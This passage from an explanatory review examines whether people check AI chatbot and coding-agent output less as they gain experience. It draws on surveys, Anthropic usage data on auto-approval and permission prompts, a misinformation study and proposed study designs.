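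Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designs that make people think help those with a high need for cognition more. Their evidence is a strict measure that required people to find the right ingredient and also choose the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved on this measure from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' improvement from 3% to 6% was not significant. The researchers analyzed the two groups separately and did not test whether one improved more than the other. For finding the right ingredient alone, the gains were similar, at 21 and 17 percentage points. Making people think first therefore seems to have mattered more than whether they enjoyed thinking.

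### Looking things up

These studies provide almost no evidence about external checking. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Jones and colleagues told students not to consult Google or textbooks and excluded those who admitted doing so. Yazan and colleagues logged page visits but didn't measure need for cognition, so their data can't show whether it explains any of the differences between people that trust left unexplained.

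The results from puzzles may not carry over to looking up facts. A person who enjoys reasoning can check a chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball problem by working it out herself. But if the chatbot names the wrong country in answer to a question about plant biodiversity, she needs a source to catch the error. Her enjoyment of thinking could lead her to search for one, or to talk herself into an answer that only sounds right.

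## Do people check less the longer they use AI?

We should expect regular users to check a chatbot's answers less over time, whether or not that is wise. How much a person enjoys thinking probably changes little in a year, but their experience with the chatbot grows with every answer. If the answers they check keep turning out to be right, they have less reason to check the next one.

### How twenty correct answers can end checking

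In the first example of the expected-cost rule, a two-minute check was worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of an error above about 4.2%, or exactly 1/24. Suppose a new user, Dana, believes at first that about 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, but isn't sure. Statisticians can represent her belief with a Beta(1,4) distribution, which treats it as if she had already seen one wrong answer and four right ones. Each answer she then checks adds one to either count. After n answers, of which k were wrong, she puts the chance of an error at

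(1 + k) / (5 + n)

If every answer is right, her estimate after n answers is 1/(5 + n). It is 10% after five answers and exactly 1/24 after 19. After the twentieth it is 4%, and a check no longer seems worth two minutes. Each error she finds postpones that point by 24 answers, so if she finds one, she keeps checking until at least the 44th.

If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, Dana is right to stop checking. If it is wrong 10% of the time, she should check every answer, but she may happen to find no errors at first. Her checks catch 80% of errors, so she finds an error in 8% of answers, and the chance that she finds none in the first 20 is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%. Other users would find an error or two and then stop after a long run of right answers. Including them, about 27% of people in Dana's position would eventually stop.

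Once Dana stops checking, she no longer sees the errors that would correct her belief. She loses an average of six minutes to wasted work per unchecked answer, compared with 3.2 minutes if she checked (two for the check and 1.2 for the errors it misses). A user who keeps checking can find out that the chatbot is better than she thought, but after she stops, she can't easily find out that it is worse. Biswas's simulation of overreliance makes a similar assumption.

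Some errors come to light without a check, for example when a recipe fails or a colleague notices a wrong date. For its *Discernment toolkit*, the AI company Anthropic interviewed 129 participants in its Claude Academy about how they judged the work of its chatbot, Claude. Catching an error too late often prompted them to adopt new ways of checking. But people who take part in such a program may be unusually reflective, and the interviews could not cover errors that participants never discovered.

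Dana could also keep checking one answer in ten. This would take her an average of 12 seconds per answer, and she would still find about one error in every 125 answers.

The example assumes that the chatbot's error rate stays the same and that all answers are alike. But 20 correct answers about cooking are little evidence of how well a chatbot answers questions about tax law. Experience can also encourage checking, since users may learn which answers tend to be wrong and how to check them quickly. Bouyzourn and Birch found that students who used ChatGPT more also trusted it more, which fits the example, but they surveyed each student only once.

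### Six months at a German university

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* covers a longer period, about six months. Researchers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology surveyed students and academic staff in three waves about how they solve problems with AI, with 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8.

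The paper's abstract reports that people's confidence in verification declined as they relied on AI more. The table shows the share of participants who were confident they could check whether a solution was correct.

| Type of problem | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

Confidence in checking was lower for harder problems in every wave. It was also lower in the last wave than in the first for all three types of problem, although it rose in the second wave for difficult and complex problems. The drop in accuracy in the abstract, from 95.2% to 47.8%, is across four problems of increasing difficulty, not over time.

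The researchers ran no significance tests. For difficult problems, the percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people in the first wave and 15 of 22 in the last. If we treat these as separate groups, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 42 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

The group also changed between waves as people joined and left. The share of students rose from 43% in the first wave to 61% in the last, while the share of participants with a postgraduate education fell from 62% to 52%. Each wave used the same four mathematical problems, but participants in the last wave found some of them harder. For example, 61% rated a profit-maximization problem as complex, up from 32% in the first wave. Either using AI had made people less sure of themselves or the later participants were less comfortable with mathematics.

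The survey measured whether people felt able to check, not whether they checked. Someone who feels less able to check may stop trying, but a user who finds she missed several errors may also rate her ability lower and then check more carefully.

One question came closer to measuring behavior by asking participants to choose the sequence of steps that best described how they solve hard problems. Nobody in the first wave chose the sequence of asking ChatGPT, then searching the internet, then thinking about the problem. Two people chose it in the second wave and three in the third. The most popular sequence in the third wave, chosen by 39%, put the internet search before ChatGPT, so the search could not have been a check on ChatGPT's answer. Some people may have checked during the final step, "further processing", but the survey can't show this.

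The paper also reports that the share of participants using AI for "checking of correctness" rose from 52% to 70%. These participants used AI to check work, so the figure doesn't measure how many people checked the AI's output.

Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) had already reported the third wave separately in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*. They found a gap of up to 80.8 percentage points between how often participants believed ChatGPT's solution was correct and how often answers were correct. The later paper gives a gap of 34.6 points for the most complex problems. Participants rated ChatGPT's solution only if they had used it, while the accuracy figures seem to include everyone who submitted an answer, so the gap may compare different groups.

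Huemmer and colleagues also compare the first two waves. They say that people's approaches to verification became more sophisticated, but that some participants settled into habits of checking too little. Both could be true of different people, but the surveys did not record what anyone checked.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

Company logs cover far more people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people who had used Claude Code for different numbers of sessions. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that can read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions.

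| Behavior | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. The newer users in the first row had fewer than 50 sessions, and the experienced users had about 750. The comparison for interruptions starts with users who had about ten sessions.

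Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people who approve actions automatically haven't stopped paying attention.

This is plausible, but interruptions could also rise without closer attention if experienced users give the agent longer jobs. If the chance of an interruption each minute stayed the same and turns became twice as long, the share of turns with an interruption would rise from 5% to almost 10% (1 − 0.95²). Someone who approves every action by hand can also refuse a bad one without interrupting, and the interruption rate doesn't count these refusals.

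Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user provided missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data more skeptically, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

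Anthropic gives other possible reasons for the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Automatic approval is also off by default, so some of the rise in its use may come from users discovering the option. Software is unusually easy to test, so people in other fields might be slower to give up approving each step.

Approving an action is also different from checking an answer. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the agent to write a program that adds sales tax to her invoices. When the agent asks to edit a file, she decides whether the edit is safe and within the task. Her approval doesn't establish that the program uses the right tax rate. If she approved every edit without reading it, the approval figures would make her look careless, even if she then tested the program on 20 old invoices. They would make her look careful if she read every edit but never tested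 the program.

Approval can also become automatic within a single session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. They may find plans more worth reading, though they also reject plans because they have changed their minds.

In an experiment described in the same post, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. About 17% of those who received it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the low overall refusal rate may not apply to ordinary work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check. Still, the drop suggests that people can stop reading repetitive requests within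 hours, without months of growing trust.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making that automated check the default on most of its individual and team plans. Logs from later sessions will therefore show less about how much freedom users choose to give the agent.

### Long-term users of a chatbot

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using ordinary chats from one week in February. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, long-term users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to simply hand Claude a task, and were more likely to work through several versions with it.

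Long-term users also had more successful conversations, by Claude's own assessment. The difference was about five percentage points overall, three when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and four after it also accounted for factors such as the model, the type of use and the country. People may get better at using Claude with practice. If so, they receive fewer wrong answers and have less reason to check each one.

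These results don't show whether long-term users check more. A user might ask Claude for another version because she found a false claim or because she wanted a friendlier tone. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Anthropic notes that early users may be more technical, and that the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and then stopped using Claude.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from a week in January 2026 for 11 behaviors, including checking facts and questioning Claude's reasoning. Users questioned the reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they refined the work over several exchanges as in those where they didn't. If long-term users refine their work more, they may also question Claude's reasoning more. However, longer conversations also give users more chances to question it. Anthropic plans to compare new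 and experienced users on these behaviors but has not yet done so.

The study also found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations that produced something like a document or a program. People may be less critical of work that looks finished, or they may test it somewhere else. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using conversation logs, because the logs don't include what users do outside the chat.

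Conversation logs miss checks that people make elsewhere, which is a serious problem for any study that uses them to measure checking. In the *Discernment toolkit* interviews, Anthropic found that checking Claude's work most often meant comparing it with something outside the conversation, such as a source, a test or another person. As people gain experience, they might learn that asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor check, and open a source instead. The logs would then show a decline in checking even though it had increased.

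### Four weeks of judging news

If people lose skill as they use AI, they could also become worse at checking it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied people's ability to recognize fake news. They recruited 105 people, of whom 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed enough attention checks.

In each session, participants saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, and judged which were real. They then discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again. The chatbot tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help. Rani and colleagues had removed the items that their system misclassified in testing, so the chatbot should nearly always have been right. Participants were in much the same position as Dana in her first 20 answers.

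The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while people were using it. But when they judged new items immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session (p < 0.001). Almost all of this drop was on fake items.

In their abstract, Rani and colleagues highlight this result and suggest that AI may harm people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. They accept, though, that the result may have come from participants being tired after the conversations or briefly used to having help. Judgments participants made at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, are a better test of lasting skill. Accuracy on these fell by only 6.8 points, which was not significant (p = 0.127, 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

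The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot. Boredom or a harder set of items could have lowered accuracy in the later sessions. People who dropped out might have done better or worse than those who stayed.

The study measured how well people judged news by eye, not whether they looked up headlines. A loss of skill could still affect checking. Under the expected-cost rule, a user whose checks catch fewer errors has reason to check fewer answers. But someone who no longer trusts her own judgment might look up headlines more often. The net effect on checking would be hard to predict from accuracy alone.

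### What could explain a decline

None of these studies followed the same people for months and recorded how often they checked. The closest is the two-week study by Elangovan and colleagues, but its participants used a tool designed to make them more careful, so it is weak evidence of how experience alone affects checking.

If a better study did find a decline, it could have several causes. One possible cause is habit. People might stop thinking to check, as they seem to stop reading permission requests, without ever deciding that a check isn't worth two minutes. They might then not start again if the chatbot became worse.

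A decline in checking could also be a reasonable response to better models. If a new model lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 3%, a two-minute check is no longer worth the time under the rule, even for a careful user. She would also be right to stop if the model hadn't changed but she had learned from experience that it was more accurate than she first believed.

The average rate of checking can fall even if no individual user checks less. For example, a group of 100 new users might include 50 who check 80% of answers and 50 who check 20%, for an average of 50%. Over six months, 30 of the careful users might give up on AI because checking takes up most of the time AI saves them, and 10 of the others might also leave. The remaining 60 would check 40% of answers on average, even if each of them checked as often as before.

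A change in tasks can have the same effect. Suppose someone checks 70% of factual answers and 20% of edits to her own writing. If half her requests are factual and half are edits, she checks 45% of answers. If factual requests later fall to a fifth of the total and the rest are edits, she checks 30%.

The tasks people use AI for change quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. These figures describe all users together, so new users with different needs may account for some of the change.

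A shift from repairing code to writing reports and doing more valuable work could make users check less or more. A user can test repaired code by running it, but may need to open several sources to check a written report, which is slower and less attractive. Missed errors also do more harm in more valuable work, which makes checking more worthwhile.

### How a study could tell the causes apart

Each explanation calls for different evidence.

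| Possible cause | What a study would need |
|---|---|
| Habit | A truthful warning to randomly chosen users that the AI has become less reliable, to see who starts checking again |
| Better models | Some users who keep the old model while others receive the new one |
| Careful users leaving | Records of how often people checked before they left |
| Different tasks | The same test questions, or very similar ones, repeated over time |

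Waiting to see whether people notice new errors on their own would be a poor test of habit. After 100 correct answers, Dana puts the chance of an error at 1/105, or just under 1%. Learning of three errors in a row would raise her estimate only to 3.7%, and she would need a fourth to reach the threshold at which she starts checking again. Someone who updates her beliefs sensibly can therefore look like someone acting out of habit. A warning is a better test because it gives people a reason to change their estimate at once, although it may also remind habitual users to check.

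It is also hard to separate experience from the date. For any user,

length of use = today's date − date of first use

If researchers compare new and experienced users on the same day, both groups can have the same model, but people who started earlier may differ from those who started later. If researchers follow the same people for a year, the models improve during that time. Surveying more people doesn't solve either problem.

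To help test whether people check less as they gain experience, a company could give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its staff in January and to the other half in July. In July, both groups would have the same model and would differ only by chance in personality and job, but one would have six months of experience. Researchers could then give everyone the same questions, include some wrong answers, and log which sources people opened. They would also need to include employees who had stopped using the assistant, since leaving them out would again mean losing careful users from the data.

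Such a study would have to be much larger than the German survey. Suppose 50% of new users and 40% of experienced users check a particular answer. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number only a little if most people check either every answer or none, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Measuring the January group before they started and again in July would help more, because researchers could compare each person's behavior before and after. They would still need the July group to tell how much of the change would have happened without six months of use.
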